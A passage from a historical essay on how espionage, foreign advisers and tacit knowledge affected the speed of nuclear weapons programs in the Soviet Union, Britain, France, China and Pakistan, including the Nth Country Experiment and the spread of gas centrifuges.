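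Kurchatov, who had the intelligence papers, also misjudged how long the plants would take. His first target for the bomb was 1947. Beria had to tell Stalin that the program would miss it, and the date then slipped to 1949. The program looked very fast in Washington, but it was two years behind its original target.

### Copying a bomb that worked

The first Soviet bomb was a copy, or near copy, of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers also had their own ideas that they thought were better. When new American designs arrived through espionage in 1948, Kurchatov praised the material but considered his own design more efficient.

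Khariton told The Independent that the Soviets copied the American design because relations with the Americans were getting worse and they had a plan for a bomb that had already been tested. "It was decided we should first build a bomb we already knew would work," he said. He told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had made this decision under pressure to build quickly. Beria also had strong reasons to want a copy of a tested bomb. He could not judge the physics and did not trust the physicists, and copying meant he had to take less on their word. When engineers showed him their plutonium, he asked how he could know it was plutonium. After the 1949 test, he drove to see a physicist who had watched an American test three years earlier and asked whether the two had looked alike.

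The scientists also had reasons to avoid a failure. Peierls writes that Stalin and Beria had a list of the scientific leaders they would arrest if the tests failed. Holloway thinks the story is untrue, since nobody has found such a list, but he takes it as a fair sign of what the scientists feared.

The Soviet Union tested an improved bomb on 24 September 1951. According to a caption in Gordin's essay, it released 38 kilotons, against about 20 for the 1949 bomb. The 25 months between the two tests are the closest thing to evidence of how much longer the Soviet designers would have needed by themselves. That figure could be too low or too high. Building the 1949 copy must have taught the designers a great deal, and they would have been slower without that experience. But they had also spent years on the copy, and might have finished their own design sooner if they had worked on nothing else.

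### The estimates

The first estimates came from Americans with no access to Soviet records. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. His stated reason was that only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb and that Fuchs knew all about it. In April 1951 Congress's atomic energy committee called Fuchs the most damaging spy in the history of nations, according to Time's *Worse Than Murder*. Asked about the committee's report in Parliament that June, the British Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, answered more cautiously that the government could only imagine what atomic knowledge the Soviet Union had, "because we cannot know" (Hansard, 1951).

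Later estimates could draw on Soviet archives and interviews, but they are still judgments. The table converts each estimate to a date and adds two Western intelligence forecasts from July 1948, which did not account for espionage.

| Source | Soviet bomb without spies | Implied time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Dean, 1950 (Fuchs alone) | August 1950 to August 1951 | 1 to 2 years |
| OSTI | August 1950 to February 1951, or later | at least 12 to 18 months |
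| Holloway's book, as summarized in Carnegie Quarterly | 1951 or 1952 | 1 year 4 months to 3 years 4 months |
| British intelligence forecast, 1948 | by January 1951 | about 1 year 4 months |
| CIA forecast, 1948 | mid-1953 | 3 years 10 months |

The agreement among the first three rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because OSTI's history cites Holloway's book as one of its two sources for the figure, so those two rows are hardly independent. Dean gave his number before anyone outside the Soviet Union knew what Kurchatov had done with the papers.

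The case for a smaller saving rests partly on the quality of Soviet physics. In *The Khariton version* (1993), Khariton and Yuri Smirnov reject the claim that intelligence officers rather than physicists were responsible for the bomb. Elsewhere they point to the nuclear research that Soviet physicists had done before 1941. RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, had found that research as advanced as any country's, according to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*. Peierls, however, writes that Soviet nuclear physics was not very strong and that its scientists were frustrated by slow news from the West. Even Russia's foreign intelligence service, which had reason to claim credit, attributed most of the work to the physicists when it admitted using foreign information, according to The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*.

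However, Kurchatov had hidden the source of his hints so well that many of the physicists sincerely believed they had found everything themselves, which weakens their testimony. Holloway says the truth was awkward for them when it came out. Khariton is a better witness because he had seen some of the papers, but he and the officers who disputed his account each had colleagues' reputations to defend.

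A better argument for a small saving is that the Soviet Union, like the United States, pursued every route at once, so part of what the spies saved may have been money and labor rather than time. Zhang Guangxiang similarly concludes that the Soviet Union could have completed all the research alone, but would have needed much more time and resources. He doesn't give a number.

The larger estimates depend on bomb design rather than plants. If the plutonium had still been ready in August 1949 without Fuchs's description, the test would have had to wait for the designers. Judging by the 1951 bomb, that wait would have been up to about two years, or somewhat more if they learned a lot from building the copy. If the plants had also been late, part of their delay would have overlapped with the designers' and added little. One to two years therefore seems a reasonable guess for the time saved, and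 three is possible. A saving of four years would require the spies to have sped up the plants by years too, and the comparison with the American stages gives little support for that.

### Why the CIA expected a bomb in 1953

The CIA's forecast left out any help from espionage, because its analysts believed until at least 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. But the analysts also made no allowance for the Smyth Report or for the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work, which Steury calls incalculable. The forecast therefore doesn't isolate the effect of espionage.

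But a mistake about uranium was the main reason the analysts pushed the date back to 1953. They relied on prewar geological surveys and on export controls, and they thought the shortage of good ore canceled any benefit from German scientists or spies. In late 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun making very pure calcium, a material used in producing uranium metal. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The analysts calculated from these shipments that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but they set the figure aside because they didn't believe there was enough ore.

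Groves and the industrialists who had built his plants also underestimated how quickly the Soviets could build factories. Houghton (2014) reports in *Industrial Hubris* that Walter Carpenter, the president of DuPont, told a government committee in June 1945 that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, even with the basic plans. They had a plutonium reactor running less than three years after Stalin's edict. Groves wrote in 1948 that even the complete blueprints of the Manhattan Project would not have given the Soviet Union a bomb within a decade. He was right that blueprints were not enough without factories, but Stalin got the factories built much sooner than Groves expected.

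One CIA calculation came close to the date of the first Soviet test, August 1949. In June 1947 the analysts thought that the Soviets had, at best, a small pilot reactor like the one Fermi had started in December 1942. As a worst case, they assumed that the Soviets would match the American pace of 31 months from that reactor to a bomb, which made January 1950 the earliest possible date. The Soviet reactor had in fact been running since December 1946. Counting 31 months from then gives July 1949, one month before the test.

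## How much did experienced people and foreign advisers help Britain, France and China?

Kurchatov had Fuchs's papers but no colleague who had helped to build an atomic bomb, whereas Britain had several such people. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, it had sent a large team to the Manhattan Project. The team's members at Los Alamos included William Penney, who later led the design of the British bomb, and Fuchs, who then worked in Britain's own atomic research until his arrest early in 1950. Britain still took five years and nine months from decision to test, compared with four years for the Soviet Union, which suggests that experienced people were not what a follower needed most.

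### Britain after the 1946 Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from its American sources, as Dennis notes, several months before Attlee's ministers decided to build a bomb. In his Nuclear Museum interview, Norris describes the American attitude of 1945 and 1946 as a wish to cut off all information, "especially to the British". Physicists back from Los Alamos could still use what they remembered, but they could no longer ask the Americans about results they had forgotten or parts of the problem they had never worked on.

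The British scientists also came home knowing much more about the bomb than about the factories that made its plutonium, because Britain had placed no team at Hanford comparable to the one at Los Alamos. Norris says that they had picked up "many hints of how to do things" and soon used them, but still had to build a small Manhattan Project of their own. "Hints" seems a fair description of what they knew about the plants, but too weak for what those who had worked at Los Alamos knew about the bomb.

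The British had to rework parts of the bomb too. According to Dennis, Britain and the Soviet Union both had trouble copying the bomb the Americans tested in July 1945. During the war, American crews had finished assembling the weapon in flight. The British found this very hard, and because they feared their bomb might arm itself, they ended up with a slightly different design. Dennis concludes that tacit knowledge "didn't so much move as it was invented anew". That may be too strong for a team that included Los Alamos veterans, and he doesn't estimate how long the reinvention took.

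The date of Britain's first test depended more on the plutonium. It came from two reactors at Windscale, on the northwest coast of England. The first started in October 1950, three years and nine months after the decision to build the bomb, and the test followed two years later, off Australia. The Soviet Union had been faster at both stages, taking two years and ten months to start its first production reactor and another fourteen months to test a bomb. The most likely reason is that Stalin spent much more.

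The men from Los Alamos could therefore have made the test happen sooner only if Britain would have needed more than five and a half years to design a bomb without them, and nobody knows whether it would have.

### France's civil program

France had fewer experienced people, and none of them had worked on a bomb. In 1940 Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assistants to the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, escaped the German invasion on a British ship with 185 kilograms of heavy water, a rare form of water that some reactors need. Kowarski later helped build Canada's first reactor. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist on the wartime Canadian project, learned there how to extract plutonium from uranium that had been in a reactor. When they and others went home, Groves worried that they would tell everything to Joliot-Curie, a Communist, and that he would tell Moscow.

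France set up its atomic energy agency, the Commissariat à l'Énergie Atomique (CEA), in October 1945, with Joliot-Curie as its scientific head. It had people who knew about reactors, but it had no uranium. The mining company in the Belgian Congo that had worked with Joliot-Curie's group in the 1930s was now selling all its uranium to the United States. *The Road to Self-Reliance of the First French Atomic Bomb* (Li, 2022) describes how the CEA trained its own prospectors, starting with a class of fifty in December 1945. The CEA also developed its own search method. A few men walked in line 25 meters apart with radiation counters, covering up to 20 hectares a day. In November 1948 they confirmed a large vein at La Crouzille, near Limoges. By September 1952 France had still produced only 60 tons of uranium, less than the Soviet team had found in one German town in 1945.

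France's reactor work went better. American intelligence officers thought in July 1946 that France had too little uranium to start an atomic research program any time soon, but its first reactor was running in 1948. Kowarski, who led the team, regarded low-power reactors of this kind as fairly simple to build, but he had already helped to build one. The second reactor, running by 1952, was cooled with compressed gas because France had to import its heavy water from Norway in strictly controlled amounts. It could make about half a kilogram of plutonium a year.

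Whether France should make plutonium in quantity was a political question. Joliot-Curie opposed atomic bombs, and the government dismissed him in 1950 for his Communist Party membership and his role in the international peace movement. In July 1951 his successor, Francis Perrin, still opposed building reactors to produce plutonium because he wanted to keep French research away from weapons. A month later Félix Gaillard, the junior minister responsible for the CEA, persuaded its researchers to accept a plan to develop civil nuclear power rapidly and make plutonium on a large scale. With the budget in mind, Gaillard wanted to show that the research would soon have industrial uses.

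The CEA also had to choose between plutonium and enriched uranium. Enrichment required a separation plant that the government was unlikely to pay for, more natural uranium than France had, and knowledge that the CEA's scientists lacked. They did know how to extract plutonium, thanks to Goldschmidt's time in Canada. His experience therefore helped to determine the material for the French bomb several years before France decided to build one. Li's main conclusion is that the choice of plutonium resulted from civil policy, not a military plan.

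The date of France's decision to build a weapon is less clear. Jo and Gartzke put it in December 1954. Richelson (2006), in *Intelligence and the French Nuclear Weapons Program*, sees no decision into the mid-1950s and places it after the fall of Guy Mollet's government in 1957. Norris stresses Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958 and wanted a bomb that did not depend on the United States. Li credits the Fourth Republic, which ended with de Gaulle's return, so in this account de Gaulle inherited a program already under way.

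If Jo and Gartzke are right, France spent nine years and five months of its lag, about two thirds of the total, without a decision to build a bomb. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because even a government that wanted a bomb in 1945 would have lacked uranium. After August 1951, the lack of a decision delayed only the work on the bomb itself, since the CEA was already planning to make plutonium for other reasons.

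By a rough estimate, politics probably delayed the French bomb by three to six years. In late 1948 France had a working reactor and a proven uranium vein. If a decision then had led to a test in five years and two months, as the real one did, France would have had its bomb about six years earlier. But the real program also benefited from the plutonium plan of 1951, and the test came eight and a half years after that plan. Allowing eight and a half years from late 1948 gives a date less than three years before the actual test.

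The United States refused to share weapons technology, so French scientists did the remaining work with little outside help and had to solve the main problems of the bomb's design themselves. The CEA led the work and the armed forces assisted. France tested the bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960.

### Soviet advisers in China

China started with less than Britain or France, but it had some good physicists. The best known, Qian Sanqiang, had worked in Paris with Joliot-Curie and his wife Irène for over a decade before going home in 1948, according to the Nuclear Museum. In April 1954 Kurchatov and the Soviet minister in charge of atomic work proposed that their government supply China with a research reactor, a cyclotron (a machine for accelerating particles), heavy water and uranium. Their letter, quoted in Ichikawa's *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”* (2019), praised other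 Chinese physicists who had studied with Max Born and Wolfgang Pauli, two of the founders of quantum physics. They presented the aid as an answer to American support for nuclear research in Western Europe.

Soviet politicians were slow to help China with nuclear weapons. In 1949 Stalin refused to let Mao's deputy, Liu Shaoqi, visit Soviet nuclear installations and had him shown a film instead. When Mao asked Khrushchev for help with nuclear weapons in October 1954, Khrushchev was taken aback. He told Mao that Soviet protection was enough and offered only a small research reactor. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, use Chinese and Russian archives to argue that each increase in aid followed a time when Khrushchev needed Mao's support against rivals at home. The largest increase came after June 1957, when Mao supported Khrushchev against an attempt to remove him.

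The agreement that followed, on 15 October 1957, was the first of its kind the Soviet Union had offered anyone, according to the Soviet official who negotiated it. (Ichikawa dates it to 15 May, but Shen and Xia trace the Chinese delegation's talks in Moscow through September, so October is more likely.) The Soviet Union promised a sample bomb and blueprints for teaching, equipment for enriching uranium, missiles, and help in designing a test site and training people to use it.

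Much of this Soviet aid arrived. China had the research reactor and the cyclotron by September 1958. The Soviet Union also sent machines for enriching uranium, including one with 250 tons of magnets that engineers had dismantled at Kurchatov's institute in Moscow. In 1958 alone it sent 111 nuclear engineers and 43 geologists. A former Chinese vice minister remembered more than 1,000 Soviet specialists in his ministry over the years, while Russian sources put the number at 640. Evgeny Vorobyev, a close aide of Kurchatov's, came to Beijing in May 1957 to train staff at Qian's institute. Shen and Xia report that the institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when he arrived and 6,000 when he left two and a half years later, though most of the 6,000 must have been beginners.

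Soviet advice on the bomb itself was narrower. From June to August 1958 a few Soviet bomb designers lectured in China. Their orders allowed each man to describe only his own part of a 1951 bomb, and the Soviet leadership turned down a proposal to share a newer one. The designers later recalled that the Chinese got everything they wanted within those limits. Other advisers never learned what they were allowed to say. According to a 1957 report to the Soviet party leadership, several of them "sank into passiveness" or repeated what had already been in the newspapers. A general going to China to teach missile troops was told to discuss only equipment already delivered. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the Chinese program, thought the Soviet Union wanted China to copy outdated weapons and stay well behind.

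### The sample that never came

China did not get the sample bomb. In the summer of 1958 its army shelled Jinmen, an island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, without consulting the Soviet Union. The shelling frightened Khrushchev, who then had to publicly offer China nuclear protection. Relations worsened further in a quarrel over an unexploded American missile, which China handed over months late and with a vital part missing.

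Soviet officials delayed sending China the sample bomb. They asked for a special storeroom, then found its security inadequate. The Chinese improved the security and the officials approved the room, but they still sent nothing. In one Russian account, the bomb and its documents sat under guard in sealed railcars for about half a year because nobody gave the order to send them. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership approved a letter suspending delivery. The stated reason was that news of the gift could wreck talks with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban.

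The Soviet leaders also argued in the letter that China would need at least two more years to produce fissile material and would not need the technical data until then. They had reason to play down the harm, but the point was fair, because a sample bomb can't speed up an enrichment plant. In Beijing, physicists at the new weapons institute started work on the bomb in early 1960 and submitted a preliminary theoretical design in March 1963, according to Zhang, the historian of China's hydrogen bomb. The test came nineteen months later. With the sample, the physicists might have finished the design much sooner, but some of those nineteen months would probably have remained, because China also had to finish its plants and build the device.

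The recall of the advisers did more damage. By 23 August 1960 all the Soviet specialists in the nuclear industry had gone. They took important blueprints with them, although some left documents behind for their Chinese colleagues. The Soviet Union had promised help with 30 industrial projects, and by September nine were complete. Nine others had to shut down entirely for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Chinese engineers who had not yet mastered the technology often had to restart a project from the beginning.

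Ichikawa thinks the state of China's plants when Soviet aid stopped partly explains why China gave priority to enriched uranium. According to China's official history, which Ichikawa quotes, the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was basically complete by then, but the plutonium reactor had only part of its foundations and nobody had settled the plans for the plant that would extract the plutonium. China's first bomb used uranium, whereas the first Soviet, British and French bombs had used plutonium.

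Premier Zhou Enlai told the ministry in July 1959 that China would start from scratch, rely on its own efforts and plan on eight years. The Chinese named the first bomb project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter. They tested the bomb on 16 October 1964, five years and three months after Zhou spoke.

### Could China have done it alone?

Historians agree that the Chinese finished the bomb themselves but disagree about how much they owed to Soviet aid before 1960. China's official history calls the aid insufficient and stresses self-reliance. Ichikawa treats the Soviet letters and memoirs as evidence against that view. Shen and Xia go further and conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six nuclear agreements it had signed with the Soviet Union.

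Soviet participants made the largest claims about how much they had helped China. Khrushchev said he had kept no secrets from the Chinese, but the restrictions on his own lecturers show that this was false. Evgeny Negin, one of the lecturers, wrote with a colleague that their mission had "done almost everything", though they admitted that some mysteries remained for the Chinese. According to McCartan's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, Soviet leaders and scientists claimed to have saved China at least fifteen years. By that estimate, China would not have built a bomb until 1979 or later without Soviet help, which is hard to believe because it built one four years after the advisers left.

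McCartan denies that China depended on Soviet aid. He points to help that was promised but never came, such as the initial designs for the research reactor. He credits steady political support and Nie's management, which left scientists free to run their own work. Much of his case rests on a study by Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, who found that China was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviet departure. But when the Soviets left in 1960, China already had a nearly finished enrichment plant, a research reactor and thousands of trained people, so its later success can't show that it would have managed without the advisers.

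The official Chinese account and Shen and Xia disagree partly because they make different comparisons. The official account compares what the Soviet Union delivered with what it had promised, and by that measure a good deal was missing. Shen and Xia compare it with no help at all, which is the relevant comparison for judging how Soviet help affected the date of China's first bomb test. The enrichment plant is the strongest evidence for their conclusion. The Soviet Union supplied much of the equipment, though not its best, for enrichment, which was the most expensive part of the American project. Without that equipment, China would have had to develop the machinery itself or finish a plutonium industry it had barely begun, and either would very likely have delayed the test past 1964. These sources don't establish by how many years.

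### Which tasks went faster

The table sorts the work in each country by whether somebody involved had done it before.

| | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had done the work before | Scientists back from Los Alamos | A few scientists back from wartime Canada | Soviet advisers, until 1960 |
| What probably went faster | Designing the bomb | First reactor, extracting plutonium | Finding uranium, research reactor, enrichment plant |
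| What the country did largely by itself | Plutonium reactors | Finding uranium, designing the bomb | Finishing the plants, most of the bomb design |
| Development time | 5 years 9 months | 5 years 2 months | 9 years 9 months |

China had the most help and took the longest, more because of where it started than because of the advisers. In 1957 its main nuclear institute had about 60 physicists, and the country was trying to build an enrichment plant with little heavy industry to support it. France looks quickest partly because its development time is counted from 1954, when its civil program had already found the uranium and chosen the route.

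Experience helped with the kind of work in which people had gained it. Kowarski's years in Canada helped France a great deal with its first reactor but not with finding uranium. The Soviet advisers in China worked mainly on the plants, where they could save years. The men from Los Alamos knew least about the plants that delayed Britain.

Foreign advisers can also be called home, as the Soviet specialists in China were in 1960. Penney and Goldschmidt could not be recalled in this way, because they were working in their own countries. But China kept the people the Soviet Union had trained. By the end of 1959, about 260 Chinese had learned nuclear engineering and design in China and the Soviet Union, and others had worked at Dubna, the joint research institute outside Moscow. The physicist Wang Ganchang was vice director at Dubna until February 1960, a few months before the Soviet specialists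 left China.

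## Why can a full description fail to pass on a skill?

Some of the Soviet advisers who left China in 1960 gave their documents to Chinese colleagues, but engineers who had not mastered the technology often had to start projects over. The usual explanation is the chemist Michael Polanyi's, quoted by Dennis, that "we can know more than we can tell."

Polanyi had a political reason for stressing tacit knowledge. He thought that Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had attacked the freedom of science, and he saw British calls for state planning of research as a similar threat. If research depends on skills that only researchers have, no ministry can run it for them. The Soviet bomb program is mixed evidence for this view. Beria ran it successfully even though he could not judge the physics, but he had to rely on physicists he distrusted, as Polanyi's idea would predict.

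Writers on nuclear weapons often use the definition of tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, gave in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes them as saying that tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". If the knowledge just hasn't been written down, a more careful author could fix the problem, but more documents won't help if nobody can write it down.

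The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser and found that they could do it only after contact with people who had already built one. He later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Some has simply not been written down, perhaps because the expert never thought a reader would need it. Some is held in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle. The rest belongs to a community, and a newcomer picks it up by working among its members. Dennis gives what looks like an example of this last kind. American weapons designers are often happy when a test comes within 25 percent of their prediction, but they debate among themselves how close is close enough.

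Dennis describes a similar case with the cyclotron, the early atom-smashing machine that E. O. Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers on it, but builders elsewhere often failed unless they had one of his students with them. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure it worked. Tuve might have succeeded without the graduate, but even he, one of the best experimenters of the 1930s with all the papers in hand, thought the extra person worth paying for.

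### Reinventing the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi apply this idea to the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that bomb designers use skills that nobody has fully written down, so a country that obtains the documents must still develop those skills, and its first bomb is partly a reinvention. They think this matters for disarmament because if the experienced designers retired without training successors, the bomb would in a qualified sense be uninvented, even though the physics would still be in the textbooks. A lasting ban on nuclear tests might have some of the same effect.

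In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, Mackenzie and Spinardi recount how Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

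The two also cite the Soviet and British copies of the American bomb, which took longer to develop than the original. This is weak evidence for their case, because they acknowledge the effort that plutonium required but don't separate the delay it caused from the delay caused by missing skills.

Their interviews are better evidence. Designers at Los Alamos and at the Livermore laboratory in California insisted that even the best computer simulations still required human judgment. According to Dennis, the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and the country never had more than about 50 people at that level. Between 10 and 30 percent of American nuclear tests checked the simulations rather than a particular weapon. Designers have an interest in being hard to replace, but governments would hardly have paid for so many extra tests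 if the simulations had been enough.

These figures describe advanced weapons built to a superpower's standards. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that a country that wants one crude bomb needs much less. They found nothing to rule out the possibility that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, and they think the South African program went some way in that direction. Their argument therefore applies mainly to advanced weapons and less to a country's first bomb.

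### Livermore's two failures

Dennis thinks Livermore's early history is an excellent example of how hard bombs are to build. The United States set up the laboratory in 1952 as its second weapons laboratory. Its designers were well trained, worked in the same country as those at Los Alamos, had the same access to secrets and could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests still failed, and one explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing.

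According to Dennis, however, the new laboratory at Livermore wanted weapons completely different from those of Los Alamos and tried novel materials and techniques, so the Los Alamos documents described bombs that Livermore had chosen not to build. An experienced team might also have failed with an untried design, so the two tests can't show how much of the trouble came from inexperience. To find that out, Livermore would have had to build a Los Alamos bomb from the documents. Soviet designers did more or less this in 1949 with stolen papers, and their bomb worked the first time.

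Inexperience may still have hurt Livermore indirectly. Designers who have seen a few of their own ideas fail are probably more cautious about putting several new ones into a first device. If so, Livermore lacked the judgment to know how far it could safely depart from a tested design, which is hard to learn from a description of that design.

### The Chinese design for Pakistan

Pakistan seems a better test, because China reportedly gave it the blueprints for a tested bomb in 1982 and enough highly enriched uranium for two. Dennis's evidence is press reports based largely on the account of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. Dennis concludes that the gift did little to speed up Pakistan's work, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build the device and recreate the skills behind it.

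He may be right, but he doesn't say when Pakistan first had a usable bomb or estimate when it would have had one without China's help. Khan is also a controversial witness. And a government can assemble a bomb without testing it or telling anyone, so outsiders can't easily tell when it was built. The case is consistent with the idea of tacit knowledge but adds little support for it.

### Three physicists and a library

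The best-known evidence on the other side is Livermore's secret Nth Country Experiment, which Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes. In the spring of 1964, with four nuclear powers and China close to becoming the fifth, Pentagon officials wanted to know which countries might come next. In response, the laboratory chose three young physicists with recent doctorates because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. It asked them to use unclassified sources to design a weapon that would significantly affect a small country's foreign relations.

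The physicists began in the university library. When they wanted to test something, they wrote a description of the experiment and passed the description through an intermediary to bomb designers whose names they didn't know. The designers calculated what would have happened and sent back the result. The physicists also ran computer models on punch cards, and the work included a few controlled explosions. In 1967, after three years of part-time work, they handed in a design.

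At first, nobody told the three physicists whether their bomb design was any good. The Pentagon sent them to brief federal agencies and research institutions, including Los Alamos. After the last briefing, at Livermore, a weapons designer told them their bomb "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. One of the three later said that their big advantage over the wartime scientists "was that we knew it could work".

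This is strong evidence that people without weapons experience can design a bomb on paper. Three people working part-time for three years put in fewer than nine person-years. The early nuclear powers took four to ten years to develop a bomb, so a design effort of that size would rarely have determined the date of a first test.

The experiment tested much less than building a bomb, though. Nobody built the device, so nobody had to cast or machine the metal, assemble the parts or find out why one of them failed, and those are the tasks in which unwritten skill should matter most. Experts at the laboratory that ran the experiment judged the design only on paper. Livermore's designers must also have thought their first two bombs would work, but both fizzled.

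The three physicists also had help that a library could not give them, because anonymous designers with years of experience calculated their test results. A real small country would have had to do each experiment itself and interpret the results. The three also had professional training, including whatever unwritten skill comes with a doctorate in physics. Dennis makes a similar point about the Manhattan Project, whose staff had no experience of bombs but a great deal of experience in related fields. Many of the young Americans had built amateur radios, which taught them to solder and to find faults in a circuit. He writes that newcomers to the bomb need both explicit and tacit knowledge of those related fields. The experiment suggests that such general training is enough for a design on paper.

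Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor for a new nuclear power was access to plutonium or uranium, not scientific knowledge. If so, it matters a good deal whether a newcomer can also acquire the machines that make the material.

### The spread of the centrifuge

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, at high speed. The Manhattan Project considered this method but dropped it because the machines kept breaking down. It used gaseous diffusion instead, which was more certain but very expensive. After the war, German and Austrian prisoners in the Soviet Union helped solve the breakdown problem, and the United States became a follower in a technology it had abandoned.

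National Security Archive's *It would "Not be too Difficult" to Build a Secret Plant* (2012) includes a 1955 CIA report in which a returned prisoner described Soviet work on centrifuges. He had seen little progress and remembered one of the Germans saying that nobody could expect the method to work on an industrial scale. American officials later found Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on a far simpler centrifuge than any in the United States or Germany. He briefed them in Washington in 1957 and spent 1958 to 1960 at the University of Virginia, reproducing what he had done for the Soviet Union. Starting from that design, a company team of no more than 15 people then built and ran a set of linked centrifuges within 15 months.

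So far this resembles Collins's laser laboratories and Lawrence's cyclotron, with one experienced man carrying the skill from one country to another. But Zippe and others then wrote reports on the machine, some of which became public, and people in other countries built centrifuges without ever meeting him. Carrigan mentions that Iraqi scientists used specifications from a 1960 report by Zippe.

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) draws on the history of twenty countries and concludes that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. R. Scott Kemp is a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former State Department adviser. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with few people and minimal technical resources. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he dates the change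 to the 1970s and 1980s. By then, the tools that were state of the art when the United States wrote its nonproliferation rules had become ordinary, while the centrifuge itself had stayed the same.

In a 2017 article in the Nonproliferation Review, Kemp looked at nine countries that gained the ability to make a bomb but did not go straight on to build one. Their programs had less reason to steal secrets or buy from smugglers, which helps his argument. Some were tiny. Australia's began with two people and had three to six researchers in its first three years. Two people who knew Brazil's program estimated its early staff, one at about ten and the other at fifteen to twenty. Kemp concludes that public information and basic technology were enough, and that governments cannot reliably stop the spread of the machine with secrecy or export controls.

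Kemp's figures on speed are less certain than his conclusion. He tested whether the average program took longer than the 15 months the American team needed, and got a p-value of 0.37. Chance alone would often produce a difference at least that large, so the data don't show that the others were slower. He warns against using his average as a prediction. He wanted to compare each country's time with its industrial strength and the priority it gave the work, but he had no staff numbers or budgets for most programs.

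Kemp also calculated how much time countries saved on the Soviet type of centrifuge if they had already worked on an older type. If skill in the field carries over, they should have been faster. The earlier program shortened the later one by an average of 0.3 months, plus or minus 11.8. The best estimate is almost no saving, but the range is wide enough to include a saving of most of a year. Kemp notes that Germany's leading centrifuge engineer, an expert on the older type, looked down on the Soviet machine, so experience may even have turned some people away from the better design.

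Kemp's nine countries all succeeded, as did those on the list of nuclear powers, but his wider study also includes weak programs. In the MIT interview, he says Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have been held back by their own institutions, because a government still has to know how to run a research program.

### Stolen plans that slowed a program

Pakistan's case fits poorly with Kemp's conclusion, because Pakistan had much more help than Australia and took longer. Khan had worked for the Dutch part of Urenco, the European enrichment company, and stole its centrifuge plans in the mid-1970s. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, uses the case to argue that stolen technology can slow a program down. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. The plans also left out the reasons for the designers' choices,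 so the Pakistanis could not tell which details mattered. The stolen machine was more complicated than the one Pakistan had been working on, and switching to it forced Pakistan to change its other enrichment plans as well.

Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the Pakistani design took six years, while home-grown programs with simpler machines took an average of two. The table compares these times with the American one and with forecasts that the American contractor Union Carbide made in 1960. The forecasts cover much more work, which explains at least part of the gap.

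| Program | Starting point | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Carbide team, from 1960 | Zippe's machine at Virginia | 15 months | A small set of linked machines |
| Home-grown programs, average | Simple design, no stolen plans | 2 years | The centrifuge design |
| Pakistan | Stolen plans for a complicated design | 6 years | The centrifuge design |
| Forecast for an industrial country | Own industry | 5 years | Weapons material |
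| Forecast for a partly industrial country | Limited industry | 6.5 years | A nuclear weapon |
| Forecast for a non-industrial country | Help from an industrial country | 8 years | A nuclear weapon |

Missing skill can't explain all four of Pakistan's extra years. Its machine was harder to build, its industry was weak, and Montgomery also blames rivalry between its uranium and plutonium programs and the lack of any oversight of Khan. But the comparison does suggest that a document can harm a follower by committing it to a route beyond its abilities. A stolen paper is supposed to settle the choice of route, but that choice may depend on skills the follower doesn't have. A follower with weak industry might do better to steal the plans for the simplest machine it can find, though it may not know which one that is.

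Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran and Libya, which had the same difficulties. Khan said that they lacked the infrastructure, trained workers and know-how to use it. North Korea did better by choosing a superior Pakistani design and soon making the parts itself. But the centrifuges did not bring forward its first nuclear test, in 2006, because that test used plutonium.

Soviet help to China in the 1950s worked much better than Khan's drawings, because advisers and training passed on much of the skill along with the equipment.

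### Weeks, years and golden hands

Carrigan recounts that Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information, yet many of their centrifuges destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually traced the fault to an ordinary habit of the assembly technicians, whose instructions had not warned them about it. They lost a number of machines and probably some weeks of work. In Collins's division of tacit knowledge, this was the easiest kind to pass on, since one added sentence would have prevented the trouble. A program may meet dozens of such problems, and the weeks add up, but a team that can experiment will solve most of them.

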